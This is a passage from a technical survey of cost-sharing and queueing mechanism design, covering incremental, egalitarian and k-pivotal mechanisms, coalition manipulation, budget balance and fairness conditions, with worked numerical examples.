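The social cost for vertex cover is at most (Hₖ + 2) times the minimum. The Hₖ comes from the m agents whom the best outcome serves but the mechanism turns away. The mechanism makes offers in order of price, and agents who have accepted before a later offer is made never leave. The first of the m to leave therefore faces the lowest price among them. Their prices add up to at most the cost C* of the best served set, so the lowest is at most C*/m. The next agent to leave faces at most C*/(m − 1), and so on. The values of these agents therefore add up to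 less than Hₘ × C*. The 2 is added because the payments may cover only half the cost.

Some primal-dual algorithms have no valid offer function. Mehta and colleagues give an example for Steiner forests using the standard rule, under which a pair stops paying once it is connected. Two pairs each pay 1.375 when everyone takes part, but either would pay only about 1.25 if the other left. If one pair received its offer first, its price would depend on a pair with a later offer, and simultaneous offers would break the second condition.

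### Charging each agent the cost it adds

In *Generalized Incremental Mechanisms for Scheduling Games*, Brenner and Schäfer give a general way to build an acyclic mechanism from any approximation algorithm. The mechanism adds agents one at a time and charges each the resulting increase in the cost of the algorithm's solution. The order of the agents still waiting for an offer can change as others accept or refuse. If the algorithm's solutions cost at most ρ times the minimum, the mechanism is ρ-budget-balanced.

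An approximation algorithm may find a cheaper solution for a larger group, and the mechanism would then have to pay an agent to join. Brenner and Schäfer rule this out by requiring a consistent order in which the cost never falls as agents join.

The method works well for scheduling. Suppose jobs of lengths 1, 2 and 3 share one machine, and the cost is the sum of their finishing times. Running the shortest first gives finishing times of 1, 3 and 6, for a total of 10. If the jobs join in this order, each adds its own finishing time to the cost and pays that amount, so the payments cover the cost exactly. Cross-monotonic prices could recover at most 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because no job can pay more than it would alone.

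The mechanism is not strongly group strategy-proof, however it breaks ties. Suppose the owners of the three jobs value the service at 1, 2.5 and 10, so the first is indifferent:

- If the mechanism serves the first job, the second refuses a price of 3 and the third pays 4. By withdrawing, the first owner could let the second have the service for 2.
- If the mechanism turns the first job away, the second pays 2 and the third pays 5. By bidding more than 1, the first owner could push the second out and lower the third's price to 4.

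For equally weighted jobs on identical parallel machines, this approach recovers the full cost, and the social cost is at most twice the minimum. When jobs have different weights, it recovers at least 83% of the cost, and the social cost is at most 2.42 times the minimum. With n jobs, Moulin mechanisms can guarantee recovery of only 2/(n + 1) of the cost in either case. But incremental prices remain inefficient when agents share a fixed cost.

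### Agents who arrive over time

A provider may have to answer each agent on arrival, so each offer can depend only on earlier bids. Schoppmann proves that any mechanism that makes each agent a single offer in this way is weakly group strategy-proof. The first coalition member to receive an offer faces the same price as under honest bidding, so that member cannot gain.

Brenner and Schäfer characterised all the weakly and strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms in a more general online model, where agents can request several levels of service. In *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this characterisation complete but point out that earlier work on online cost sharing had not considered agents who choose when to arrive. For example, if the first customer pays for a factory's new production line, every customer has a reason to wait.

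Zhang and colleagues construct a cost-sharing rule for every cost function that never falls as agents join. An agent can't lower its share by arriving later, and its share never rises when others arrive after it. Averaged over all arrival orders, its share equals its Shapley value. If a good costs 1 no matter how many agents use it, each newcomer takes over the whole bill from the previous one. The model has no private values, so it does not account for newcomers who would refuse to pay.

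### Serving the cheapest group first

Schoppmann, with Yvonne Bleischwitz and Burkhard Monien, developed egalitarian mechanisms, which are also acyclic. Such a mechanism finds the group of agents that would add the least cost per member and offers to serve each member at that price. If all accept, it fixes their price and looks for the next group among the remaining agents. If some refuse, it drops them and chooses again.

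In the example with three junction boxes, connecting any two homes costs 3, so a pair has the lowest cost per home, at 1.5. If the mechanism breaks ties in favour of homes 1 and 2, they pay 1.5 each and home 3 pays the remaining 2. These payments cover the full cost of 5, which cross-monotonic prices cannot do.

Suppose home 1 values a connection at exactly 1.5, home 2 at 3 and home 3 at 1.8. Home 3 refuses a price of 2, but if home 1 dropped out, homes 2 and 3 would become the cheapest group and connect for 1.5 each. As in the vertex cover example, home 1 can help home 3 only by giving up its own connection.

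Egalitarian mechanisms recover the full cost for any cost function. If the cost never falls when an agent joins, and serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately, the mechanisms' social cost is at most 2Hₙ times the minimum for n agents. For Steiner trees, this bound has one logarithmic factor instead of the two in the Moulin bound. Schoppmann shows that without the condition on serving groups together, the ratio of social cost to the minimum can be arbitrarily large with only four agents.

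Finding the cheapest group can require checking every possible group, and computing the cost of even one group may be NP-hard. The search is much smaller in some scheduling problems, where replacing a job with a shorter one never raises the cost. The mechanism then needs to check only one group of each size, made up of the shortest remaining jobs.

### Protection against individuals only

In *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design*, Georgiou and Swamy drop protection against coalitions and guarantee only ordinary strategy-proofness, which lets them obtain efficient mechanisms for many more problems.

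The first reduction starts with any strategy-proof mechanism that keeps the social cost within α times the minimum, even if it recovers little of the cost. The mechanism must also be non-bossy, meaning that if a served agent changes its bid and is still served, the outcome stays the same. The reduction divides the cost of serving the agents selected by the mechanism equally among them, and drops agents who cannot afford their share until everyone left can.

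Each served agent then pays the lowest bid with which it would still have been served. An agent never loses the service by raising its bid, so these prices make the mechanism strategy-proof. Non-bossiness ensures that no agent could have been served with a bid below its equal share, so the payments cover the cost. The resulting social cost is at most on the order of α log n times the minimum. If the starting point is the VCG mechanism, α is 1 and the result applies to any cost function that never decreases as agents join.

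The VCG mechanism is often too slow to compute, so the second reduction provides a faster starting point. It solves a linear program in which agents can be partially served, and rejects every agent who is not fully served in the solution. An approximation algorithm then finds a network for the remaining agents. If that algorithm's cost is at most ρ times the program's optimum, the social cost is at most (ρ + 1) times the minimum.

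Together, the two reductions give a polynomial-time mechanism for Steiner trees whose social cost ratio grows only with log n. They also cover problems for which no comparable mechanism existed, such as facilities with limited capacity and networks that must survive broken links. Georgiou and Swamy allow total payments to exceed the cost because they do not consider groups that might leave together. But when serving groups together never costs more than serving them separately, no agent pays more than the cost of serving that agent alone.

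### Weakly group strategy-proof mechanisms in general

Mehta and colleagues asked for a simple characterisation of all weakly group strategy-proof mechanisms. This class includes the acyclic mechanisms but also others, such as one that offers agent 1 a fixed price and agent 2 a price that rises with agent 1's bid. Agent 1 can help agent 2 by bidding less, but can never gain from a joint misreport.

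In this mechanism, agent 2 can pay different amounts when the same agents are served, so no cost-sharing scheme describes it. Conditions on such schemes, like fence monotonicity, therefore cannot characterise the whole class. Schoppmann shows that these conditions could be enough for a slightly stronger property, because if a mechanism resists every coalition whose members refuse to give up the service, its payments depend only on who is served. Pountourakis and Vidali have since answered the characterisation question for the strong version, but it appears to remain open for the weak version when the mechanism collects all the bids before deciding.

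## Queues with payments: the k-pivotal mechanisms

Every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism for a queue is a VCG mechanism, so a designer who wants to keep efficiency and resist coalitions has to find suitable VCG transfers. In an efficient queue these have a simple form. When agent i joins, everyone behind i waits one more period, and nobody ahead of i has to wait longer. The cost that i imposes on the others is therefore the sum of the waiting costs behind i, and one can write any VCG transfer as

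*tᵢ = −(sum of the reports of the agents behind i) + gᵢ(the others' reports)*

The first term is a charge, and the second works as a refund that can depend in any way on the others' reports but not on i's own.

With waiting costs of 9, 5 and 2 per period and no refunds, the agents pay 7, 2 and 0. If the third agent reported more than 5 to overtake the second, they would save 2 in waiting costs but pay 5. If the first agent let the second go ahead, they would pay 5 less but wait an extra period at a cost of 9.

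The charges add up to 9, the same as the total waiting cost. These totals are always equal, because the agent in position p waits p − 1 periods, and each of the p − 1 agents ahead pays that agent's cost of waiting one period. Without refunds, the agents therefore lose twice the total waiting cost. Chun and colleagues trace the study of this problem to a 1978 paper by Dolan, whose mechanism was strategy-proof but did not balance the budget.

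### Balancing the budget pair by pair

To balance the budget, the refunds must add up to the total waiting cost. The mechanism of Suijs and Mitra achieves this with three or more agents. Kayı and Ramaekers (2008), in *Characterizations of Pareto-efficient, fair, and strategy-proof allocation rules in queueing problems*, explain the mechanism one pair of agents at a time. Their example is a city after an ice storm, where one repair service must restore power to many firms and each firm loses revenue every hour it waits.

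In each pair, the agent who goes first pays the other's waiting cost. The mechanism divides this payment equally among the n − 2 agents outside the pair, so nobody's report affects the money they receive from other pairs. With four agents whose waiting costs are 8, 6, 4 and 2, the transfers are as follows:

| Pair | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
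| 1 and 3 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −8 | −2 | 3 | 7 |

One can also calculate an agent's refund directly by ranking the other agents from the highest report to the lowest. The agent ranked q has the lower report in q − 1 of the pairs among them, so the refund includes a share (q − 1)/(n − 2) of that agent's report. With four agents the shares are 0, 1/2 and 1, so agent 4's refund is half of 6 plus all of 4, which is 7.

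This is the only efficient, balanced and strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies equal treatment of equals, which requires that agents with the same waiting cost get the same utility. Kayı and Ramaekers characterized it by these conditions, and Chun and colleagues state the result for mechanisms that always select a single queue.

To see why, suppose a second mechanism met all the conditions and paid each agent an extra amount. Equal treatment requires each mechanism to use the same refund function for everyone, so the extra must also be the same function of the others' reports for everyone. The extras must add up to zero to keep the budget balanced. If all agents report x, their extras are equal, so each is zero. Now let one agent report y. That agent's extra is still zero because it depends only on the others' reports, which are all still x. The other agents all face the same set of reports,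 so their extras are equal and must also be zero. Repeating this argument as more agents change their reports, one at a time, shows that the extra is always zero.

Hashimoto and Saitoh (2008), in *Strategy-Proof and Anonymous Rule in Queueing Problems*, replace equal treatment with a stronger condition, anonymity in welfare, which requires that if two agents swap waiting costs, they also swap utilities. Every strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies this condition is efficient, so the balanced mechanism is the only one that is strategy-proof, anonymous in welfare and balanced.

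Equal treatment alone does not guarantee efficiency. In one counterexample, the order is fixed and each agent pays the total waiting cost of all the others. If the agents' waiting costs per period are 2, 5 and 9 in that order, the first agent pays 23, the second pays 18 and loses 5 by waiting, and the third pays 5 and loses 18 by waiting. Everyone loses 23 in total, so equal agents do equally well, even though this order has the highest total waiting cost.

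The balanced mechanism also depends on serving everyone. In *Queueing Problems with Exit Option*, Kayi and Ramaekers (2026) give each agent a private value for the service and let the mechanism leave agents out. The balanced mechanism is still the only one that meets the conditions as long as efficiency requires serving everyone, but no mechanism meets them all once efficiency can require leaving someone out.

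In one of their examples, four agents have waiting costs of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and value the service at 2, 5, 7 and 6. Serving all four gives a welfare of 7, while leaving out the first gives 13. If only the first and fourth agents were present, serving both would be efficient, since it gives a welfare of 7 and serving only the fourth gives 6. The first agent's effect on the whole group is therefore no longer the sum of its effects on each of the others, the property that makes it possible to balance the budget pair by pair.

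### How two agents can both gain

With three agents, the balanced mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof. With four, two agents can cheat it. Suppose agents 2 and 3, whose costs are 6 and 4, report 7 and 3. The order stays the same, but the transfers change:

| Reports | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | −8 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| 8, 7, 3, 2 | −8.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

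Agents 2 and 3 each gain 0.5 at the expense of the other two. Neither changes their own transfer by lying, so each gain comes from the other's lie. Agent 2 pays the full amount agent 3 reports and gets half of it back, so a lower report by agent 3 helps agent 2. Agent 3's refund includes half of agent 2's report, so a higher report by agent 2 helps agent 3.

The same two positions can collude in any larger queue. Agent 2's payment includes a share (n − 3)/(n − 2) of agent 3's report, and agent 3 receives a share 1/(n − 2) of agent 2's report. With three agents the first share is zero, so agent 3 cannot help agent 2 in return.

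No other efficient, balanced and strategy-proof mechanism treats equals equally. With four or more agents, a designer who wants efficiency, a balanced budget and equal treatment therefore has to accept that some pairs can collude.

### Why the strong property is out of reach

No efficient mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof, even if a sponsor with unlimited money covers its deficits. Mitra and Mutuswami's 2006 working paper stated this result only for mechanisms that run no deficit, and the version they published in 2011 drops that condition.

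The VCG formula leads to a short proof. Let agent B's report x vary between 4 and 6, and fix the reports of everyone except A and B outside that range. If A's cost is also outside the range, changing x does not affect the order. B's transfer cannot depend on x because B's position stays the same. A's transfer cannot depend on x either. If A received more when B reported 5.5 than when B reported 4.5, a B whose true cost was 4.5 could report 5.5 and help A without hurting B. If A received less, a B whose true cost was 5.5 could do the same by reporting 4.5.

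Now compare two possible costs for A:

- If A's cost is 9, A is ahead of B and pays x. For A's transfer to stay the same, A's refund must rise by one unit for every unit that x rises.
- If A's cost is 3, A is behind B and does not pay x. A's refund must then stay the same when x changes.

A's refund cannot depend on A's own cost, so it would have to both rise with x and stay constant, which is impossible.

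### Transfers measured from position k

Weak group strategy-proofness is possible with any number of agents. Mitra and Mutuswami's k-pivotal mechanisms achieve it by choosing one position, k, whose occupant neither pays nor receives anything. The queue is efficient, and the transfers are:

- an agent ahead of position k pays the sum of the reports of everyone behind them, up to and including the agent in position k;
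- an agent behind position k receives the sum of the reports of everyone ahead of them, back to and including the agent in position k.

For waiting costs of 9, 5 and 2, there are three such mechanisms:

| k | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −7 | −2 | 0 | −9 |

With k = 3, these are the charges without refunds described at the start of the section. With k = 2, they are the transfers of the balanced mechanism for three agents. With k = 1, nobody pays, and an outside sponsor compensates everyone who waits.

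These are VCG mechanisms because each agent's refund depends only on the other agents' reports. With those reports ranked from highest to lowest, the refund is the sum of the ones ranked k or lower. With k = 2, agent 1's refund is 2, because the other reports are 5 and 2 and only the 2 counts. Agent 1 therefore pays the charge of 7 minus the refund of 2, which is 5.

Under a k-pivotal mechanism, nobody is worse off than they would be in position k with no transfer. An agent who moves ahead of position k pays at most their own waiting cost for each period saved, because everyone they pay for has an equal or lower cost. An agent who moves behind position k receives at least their own waiting cost for each extra period. In the example with k = 2, the agents' utilities are −5, −5 and 1, compared with −9, −5 and −2 if each were second with no transfer.

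Chun and Yengin show in *Welfare Lower Bounds and Strategyproofness in the Queueing Problem* that, among efficient and strategy-proof mechanisms that offer this guarantee, the k-pivotal mechanism is the one with the smallest deficit for every set of waiting costs.

An agent's refund cannot depend on their own cost, so it must be large enough to meet the guarantee whatever that cost is. The guarantee is hardest to meet when the agent's cost puts them in position k. They then owe the sum of the reports of everyone behind them, and the mechanism must refund all of it to leave them with a transfer of zero. The agents behind them are those ranked k or lower among the other agents, so the smallest possible refund is the k-pivotal one.

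If k = 1, the mechanism guarantees that nobody ends up with negative utility. Mitra and Mutuswami suspected in 2006 that only this mechanism could combine such a guarantee with efficiency and weak group strategy-proofness. They did not pursue the question because the mechanism runs a deficit whenever anyone has a positive waiting cost.

### Why a coalition cannot benefit all its members

Suppose a coalition misreports and every member strictly gains. No member can be in position k, because that position comes with no transfer and each agent is guaranteed at least that payoff by reporting honestly. The agent in position k must therefore be outside the coalition and have reported honestly.

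No coalition member can profit by changing sides relative to this outsider. If a member whose waiting cost is lower than the outsider's moves ahead of position k, they must pay at least the outsider's waiting cost for each period they save, which is more than the period is worth to them. If a member with a higher waiting cost moves behind position k, they receive at most the outsider's waiting cost for each extra period, which doesn't cover their own. A member with the same waiting cost cannot gain on either side. The misreport must therefore leave the same agents ahead of the outsider and the same agents behind.

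Suppose the joint misreport leaves some coalition members ahead of position k. The one closest to k pays only for honest outsiders. If this member is two places ahead of k, for example, it pays two outsiders' costs. If everyone else had been honest, it could have taken the same position by paying the two lowest costs among the other agents in the first k positions, which is no more than it pays after the joint misreport. Since the mechanism is strategy-proof, honest reporting would have been at least as good, so this member does not gain.

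If all the members are behind position k, the same argument applies to the member closest to it. That member receives the costs of honest outsiders. If the others had been honest, the member would have received at least as much in the same position, because the payment would have been the highest costs among the other agents from position k back.

In the example with costs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and k = 3, agent 1 pays 6 + 4 = 10, so agent 2 could reduce agent 1's payment by reporting less than 6. Agent 1 cannot reduce agent 2's payment, because agent 2 pays only agent 3's report of 4. Agent 3 could reduce both payments by reporting less than 4, but its own transfer in position k is always zero. Any other agent can help only those on the same side of position k who are further from it.

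These one-way favours are enough to violate the strong property. With costs of 9, 5 and 2 and k = 2, agent 2 can help agent 3 by reporting 6, as in the earlier example, or save agent 1 two units by reporting 3. Neither report makes agent 2 worse off.

### The axioms that lead to these mechanisms

In the 2011 paper, Mitra and Mutuswami prove that the k-pivotal mechanisms are the only mechanisms that satisfy efficiency, pairwise strategy-proofness, equal treatment of equals and weak linearity. Weak linearity means that if one agent's report changes and the queue order stays the same, every transfer changes in proportion to the change in the report.

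The argument extends the one about agents 2 and 3. Efficiency, strategy-proofness and equal treatment together imply that all agents have the same refund function. Weak linearity implies that each refund contains a share of every other agent's report, and this share depends on that other agent's rank.

Suppose agent i is directly ahead of agent j, and i's refund includes a share a of j's report. The two can both gain by misreporting together unless a is 0 or 1. Agent i gains 1 − a for every unit by which j's report falls. Agent j's refund includes the same share of i's report, because i would have the same rank in a queue without j as j would in a queue without i. Agent j therefore gains a for every unit by which i's report rises. If a is between 0 and 1, both gain when i reports slightly more and j slightly less. If a is greater than 1, both gain when both report more, and if a is negative,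 both gain when both report less.

Next, suppose there is one agent between i and j. Agent j's rank in a queue without i is one place lower than i's rank in a queue without j. If the higher rank had a share of 1 and the lower rank a share of 0, j would receive all of i's report and i would pay all of j's. The two could again help each other. The shares must therefore be 0 for every rank before some rank k and 1 from k on. These are the k-pivotal refunds, apart from any payments that do not depend on the reports.

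The theorem requires resistance only to individuals and pairs, but every mechanism it allows also prevents larger coalitions from benefiting all their members.

The 2006 version assumed continuity instead of linearity and did not require equal treatment. It also concluded that the shares had to be 0 or 1. That conclusion was too strong, since Mukherjee later found continuous, weakly group strategy-proof mechanisms with capped transfers, in which a refund rises with another agent's report only up to a limit.

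Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2014), in *Characterizations of pivotal mechanisms in the queueing problem*, replace the condition on pairs with conditions on whose waiting costs may affect an agent's utility. Under independence of preceding costs, an agent's utility does not depend on the waiting costs of those ahead of them, and under independence of following costs, it does not depend on the waiting costs of those behind. Together with efficiency, strategy-proofness, equal treatment and a mild budget condition (transfers add up to zero when all waiting costs are zero), independence of preceding costs leads to the mechanism with k = n, and independence of following costs leads to the one with k = 1.

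The first condition leads to k = n because an agent whose cost is low enough to put them last has everyone else ahead of them. Their refund therefore cannot depend on anyone's report, and the budget condition sets it to zero. Under the second condition, an agent whose cost is high enough to put them first must not be affected by anyone else. Without a refund, the mechanism would charge them the sum of the others' reports, so it has to refund the full amount, as it does when k = 1.

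Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami generalise these independence conditions to characterise the whole k-pivotal class. In these mechanisms, an agent ahead of or behind position k is affected only by the agent in that position and any agents in between.

### Which mechanisms avoid a deficit

For the four agents with costs of 8, 6, 4 and 2, a higher k turns a deficit into a surplus:

| k | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Budget |
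|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 18 | deficit of 40 |
| 2 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 10 | deficit of 10 |
| 3 | −10 | −4 | 0 | 4 | surplus of 10 |
| 4 | −12 | −6 | −2 | 0 | surplus of 20 |

Mitra and Mutuswami prove that a k-pivotal mechanism never runs a deficit if and only if

*k ≥ (n + 1)/2*

The condition is necessary because, when all agents have the same cost x, the transfers add up to n(n + 1 − 2k)x/2, which is positive if k is below (n + 1)/2.

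The condition that k is at least (n + 1)/2 is sufficient for the mechanism to collect at least as much as it pays out. The mechanism collects the report of the agent in position 2 once, the report from position 3 twice, and so on up to position k. It pays out the report from position n − 1 once, the report from position n − 2 twice, and so on forward to position k. Under the condition, each report it pays out can be matched with one it collects from the same position or an earlier one. Reports never increase towards the back of the queue, so each collected report is at least as large as the one it is matched with.

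The smallest k that meets the condition leaves the smallest surplus. For four agents, this is k = 3, which leaves a surplus of 10. The mechanism cannot simply refund this money, because a refund that depended on an agent's own report would give that agent a reason to lie.

If the money leaves the group, the four agents lose 20 by waiting and 10 in payments, or 30 in total. They would also lose 30 under a random order without payments, where each agent would wait 1.5 periods on average. In this case, the surplus cancels the agents' entire gain from an efficient order. The balanced mechanism would limit their loss to 20, but agents 2 and 3 could manipulate it.

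With an odd number of agents, k can be the middle position, and the amounts the mechanism collects and pays out then partly cancel. With costs of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and k = 3, the transfers are −14, −6, 0, 6 and 10. The surplus is 4, the difference between the costs of the second and fourth agents. With more agents, the surplus includes more of these differences.

With three agents and k = 2, only the middle agent's report enters the budget. The first agent pays an amount equal to that report and the third agent receives the same amount, so the budget balances. A queue with an even number of agents has no middle position. With two agents, for example, the mechanism either pays the second agent an amount equal to the first agent's report or charges the first agent an amount equal to the second agent's report. Three is therefore the only number of agents for which a mechanism in this class always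 balances its budget.

### Balanced budgets without equal treatment

A mechanism that favours some agents over others might both balance the budget and resist collusion by pairs, but only if there are more than two agents. With two, no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism balances the budget, even if the agents never collude.

In 2006, Mitra and Mutuswami claimed that continuity, efficiency, weak group strategy-proofness and budget balance are incompatible for every number of agents except three. For four or more agents, their proof requires the refund shares to be 0 or 1, but continuity alone does not guarantee this, as the capped transfers show.

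According to Mukherjee, the published paper makes the narrower claim that with two or four agents, no mechanism combines efficiency, pairwise strategy-proofness, weak linearity and budget balance. For five or more agents, the result about pairs in the balanced mechanism rules out such a combination if equals must be treated equally. It does not settle whether a mechanism that treats equals differently could balance the budget and still be pairwise strategy-proof.

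## Several servers, unequal jobs and fairness in queues

The k-pivotal mechanisms were designed for one server and jobs of equal length. Mukherjee allows several machines with different speeds and looks for efficient mechanisms that are still weakly group strategy-proof.

### Machines of different speeds

Suppose a bank has two clerks, one who takes 2 minutes per customer and one who takes 5. The fast clerk can finish jobs after 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, and the slow clerk after 5 and 10. For four customers, an efficient mechanism uses the four earliest finishing times, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and assigns them in order of waiting cost, with the earliest going to the customer whose cost is highest. The third customer in that order goes to the slow clerk. Mukherjee counts waiting time until a job finishes, because second place with a fast clerk can be better than first place with a slow one.

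The VCG charges now depend on the gaps between finishing times. If the customers' waiting costs are 8, 6, 4 and 2 per minute, the first customer delays the others by 2, 1 and 1 minutes, which costs them 2 × 6 + 4 + 2 = 18. The k-pivotal payments change in the same way. With k = 3, the first customer pays 2 × 6 + 4 = 16, the second pays 4, the third pays nothing and the fourth receives 4. A coalition still cannot make all its members better off by misreporting.

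### Two agents and a cap on refunds

Mukherjee finds every efficient and weakly group strategy-proof mechanism for two agents, assuming that transfers are zero when nobody minds waiting. As in any VCG mechanism, the agent in front pays for the delay it causes, and each agent gets a refund that depends only on the other's report. If the two finishing times differ by d, the refund must be

*refund of i = d × min{the other agent's report, η}*

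The cap η is the same for both agents and can be anything from zero to infinity. With one server, d is 1. If the agents' waiting costs are 9 and 5, different caps give these transfers:

| Cap η | First agent pays | Second agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| none | 0 | 9 |

The top row is the k-pivotal mechanism with k = 2, and the bottom row is the one with k = 1.

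Under these rules, the agent in front never receives money, and the agent behind never receives more than dη. If the lower of the two costs is at most η, the agent in front already pays nothing. If it is above η, so is the higher cost, and the agent behind already receives dη. In either case, one of them cannot gain from a misreport that keeps the order the same. Mukherjee shows that they cannot both gain by swapping places either.

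A refund that starts flat and then rises would not prevent joint misreporting. Suppose each agent got back only the part of the other's report above 3. With costs of 9 and 5, the first agent would pay 3 and the second would receive 6. If they reported 10 and 1 instead, both would gain, because the first would pay 1 and the second would receive 7.

The refund matches the formula except when the other agent reports exactly η. It may then be lower, but only for one of the two agents. If both refunds could be lower, two agents with costs of exactly η could both gain by reporting slightly more. Requiring equal treatment of equals rules out this exception.

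### More than two agents

For larger groups, Mukherjee assumes that refunds change continuously with the reports and that no two finishing times are the same. By applying the two-agent result to pairs of neighbours in the queue, he shows that every refund must be a sum of capped reports:

*refund of i = Σ d(r) × min{θⱼ, cap}*

The sum runs over all agents j other than i, where r is j's rank among those agents and d(r) is the gap between finishing times r and r + 1. The cap can depend on who i and j are and on how all the others are ranked. The proof uses only coalitions of two, so pairwise strategy-proofness is enough to imply this form.

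The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three agents share one server, and each gets back the higher of the other two reports. This amounts to no cap for rank 1 and a cap of zero for rank 2. With costs of 9, 5 and 2, the first agent pays 7 − 5 = 2, the second receives 9 − 2 = 7 and the third receives 9. If the first and third agents instead report 10 and 1, the first pays 1 and the third receives 10, so both gain.

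Mukherjee proves that the mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if each cap depends only on the rank r and the caps never fall from one rank to the next. The k-pivotal mechanisms have caps of zero before rank k and no caps from rank k on. Other caps give mechanisms in between, as in this example with one server and costs of 8, 6, 4 and 2:

| Caps for ranks 1, 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Budget |
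|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none, none (k = 2) | −6 | 0 | 6 | 10 | deficit of 10 |
| 0, 3, none | −7 | −1 | 3 | 7 | deficit of 2 |
| 0, 0, none (k = 3) | −10 | −4 | 0 | 4 | surplus of 10 |

The proof resembles the one for k-pivotal mechanisms, where the agent in position k has a fixed transfer. Here the agent with the fixed transfer is the first in the queue whose report is no higher than the cap for its position, or the last agent if there is no such report. In the middle row this is agent 3, who receives 3. If the costs were 8, 2.5, 2 and 1, it would be agent 2, who would receive nothing.

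Mukherjee's necessary condition allows some mechanisms that pairs can manipulate, and his sufficient condition may exclude some that pairs cannot manipulate. He hopes that his rank-based caps are the only possibility for continuous mechanisms that treat equals equally, but he has not proved it.

He also gives a three-agent mechanism meant to show that his sufficient class is incomplete, but a pair of agents can manipulate it. The mechanism refunds every report in full, except that agents 1 and 2 get no refund of each other's report when that report exceeds agent 3's. When the agents truthfully report costs of 9, 5 and 2, agent 1 pays 5, and agent 3 receives 14 and waits two periods. If agents 1 and 3 instead report 20 and 6, agent 1 pays nothing, and agent 3 receives 20 and waits one period.

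### Envy

A mechanism satisfies no-envy if no agent would prefer another's position and transfer to its own. In a single-server queue, this means each agent must receive more than the agent directly ahead, by an amount between their two waiting costs. If the difference were smaller, the agent behind would envy the agent ahead, and if it were larger, the agent ahead would envy the agent behind.

The k-pivotal mechanisms meet this condition. Up to position k, the difference between neighbours' transfers equals the waiting cost of the agent behind, and after position k it equals that of the agent ahead. In the bottom row of the table, the differences are 6, 4 and 4, which lie between the neighbours' costs of 8 and 6, 6 and 4, and 4 and 2. Agents further apart do not envy each other either, because the differences add up. No-envy is therefore compatible with weak group strategy-proofness. *Egalitarian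 Equivalence and Strategyproofness in the Queueing Problem* (Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami, 2013) also reports this result.

Kayı and Ramaekers are credited with showing that no-envy is also compatible with a balanced budget, but their result covers only individual misreports. Yengin and Chun (2020), in *No-envy, solidarity, and strategy-proofness in the queueing problem*, also consider only individual misreports. They describe all the envy-free, strategy-proof mechanisms, then add solidarity conditions, which concern how a change in one agent's waiting cost or in the number of agents affects everyone else. The remaining mechanisms extend the k-pivotal mechanisms with k = n and k = 1.

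### A common reference bundle

Egalitarian equivalence is a different idea of fairness. It requires that, for any set of waiting costs, there is a position and transfer, called the reference bundle, that every agent finds exactly as good as its own.

Chun and colleagues show that, in an efficient and strategy-proof mechanism, the reference position must be the same whatever the agents report. If it is position r, the transfers must be

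*tᵢ = Σ (r − position of j) × θⱼ + c*

where the sum runs over all the other agents j, and c is a constant. With costs of 9, 5 and 2, r = 2 and c = 0, the transfers are −2, 7 and 9. Each agent is then exactly as well off as it would be in second place with a transfer of 7.

This is the mechanism that refunds the highest of the other reports, which the first and third agents could manipulate. The same problem arises for every r, because an agent ahead of position r can increase everyone else's transfer by reporting a higher value, and an agent behind it can do so by reporting a lower one. With three or more agents, at least two are not in position r, and each can help the other with a small misreport that leaves the order unchanged. Therefore, no efficient and egalitarian-equivalent mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof, or even pairwise strategy-proof. With two agents, one is always in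 position r and cannot help the other, so the mechanisms resist manipulation by pairs.

Also, none of these mechanisms always balances the budget, and only those with r = 1 and c ≤ 0 never run a deficit. With r = 1 and c = 0, each agent pays the total waiting cost of all the others. In the example, the agents pay 9, 4 and 5, so each agent's payment and waiting cost add up to 9, and the mechanism collects 18.

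With four or more agents, egalitarian equivalence conflicts with no-envy even if nobody misreports. Chun and colleagues show that if two neighbours in the queue have different waiting costs and do not envy each other, the reference position must be one of their two positions. It would therefore have to be among both the first two positions and the last two, which do not overlap.

### Guaranteed minimum welfare

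A designer can also guarantee each agent a minimum level of welfare. The k-pivotal mechanisms, for example, guarantee each agent at least the welfare of being served in position k with no transfer. Chun and Yengin (2017) study this guarantee in *Welfare lower bounds and strategy-proofness in the queueing problem*, but they consider only individual misreports.

A smaller k gives a stronger guarantee but costs more. A natural target is to make everyone at least as well off as they would be in a random order without transfers, where the average position is (n + 1)/2. When the number of agents is odd, the k-pivotal mechanism for the middle position meets this target without a deficit.

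Four agents have waiting costs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 per period. In a random order, each waits 1.5 periods on average, so agent 3 has an average loss of 6. The mechanism with k = 3 leaves agent 3 with a loss of 8, so it misses the target of making no agent worse off than in a random order on average. The mechanism with k = 2 meets the target but runs a deficit of 10. The balanced mechanism of Suijs and Mitra also meets it here, with utilities of −8, −8, −5 and 1, but agents 2 and 3 can manipulate that mechanism.

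### Jobs of different lengths

In a sequencing problem, jobs take different amounts of time. The lengths are public, and only the waiting costs are private. *Generalized welfare lower bounds and strategyproofness in sequencing problems* (Banerjee, De and Mitra, 2024) gives an example of three agents with waiting costs of 9, 4 and 1 and jobs that take 3, 2 and 1 periods. The efficient order ranks agents by waiting cost divided by job length. These ratios are 3, 2 and 1, so agent 1 goes first and agent 3 last.

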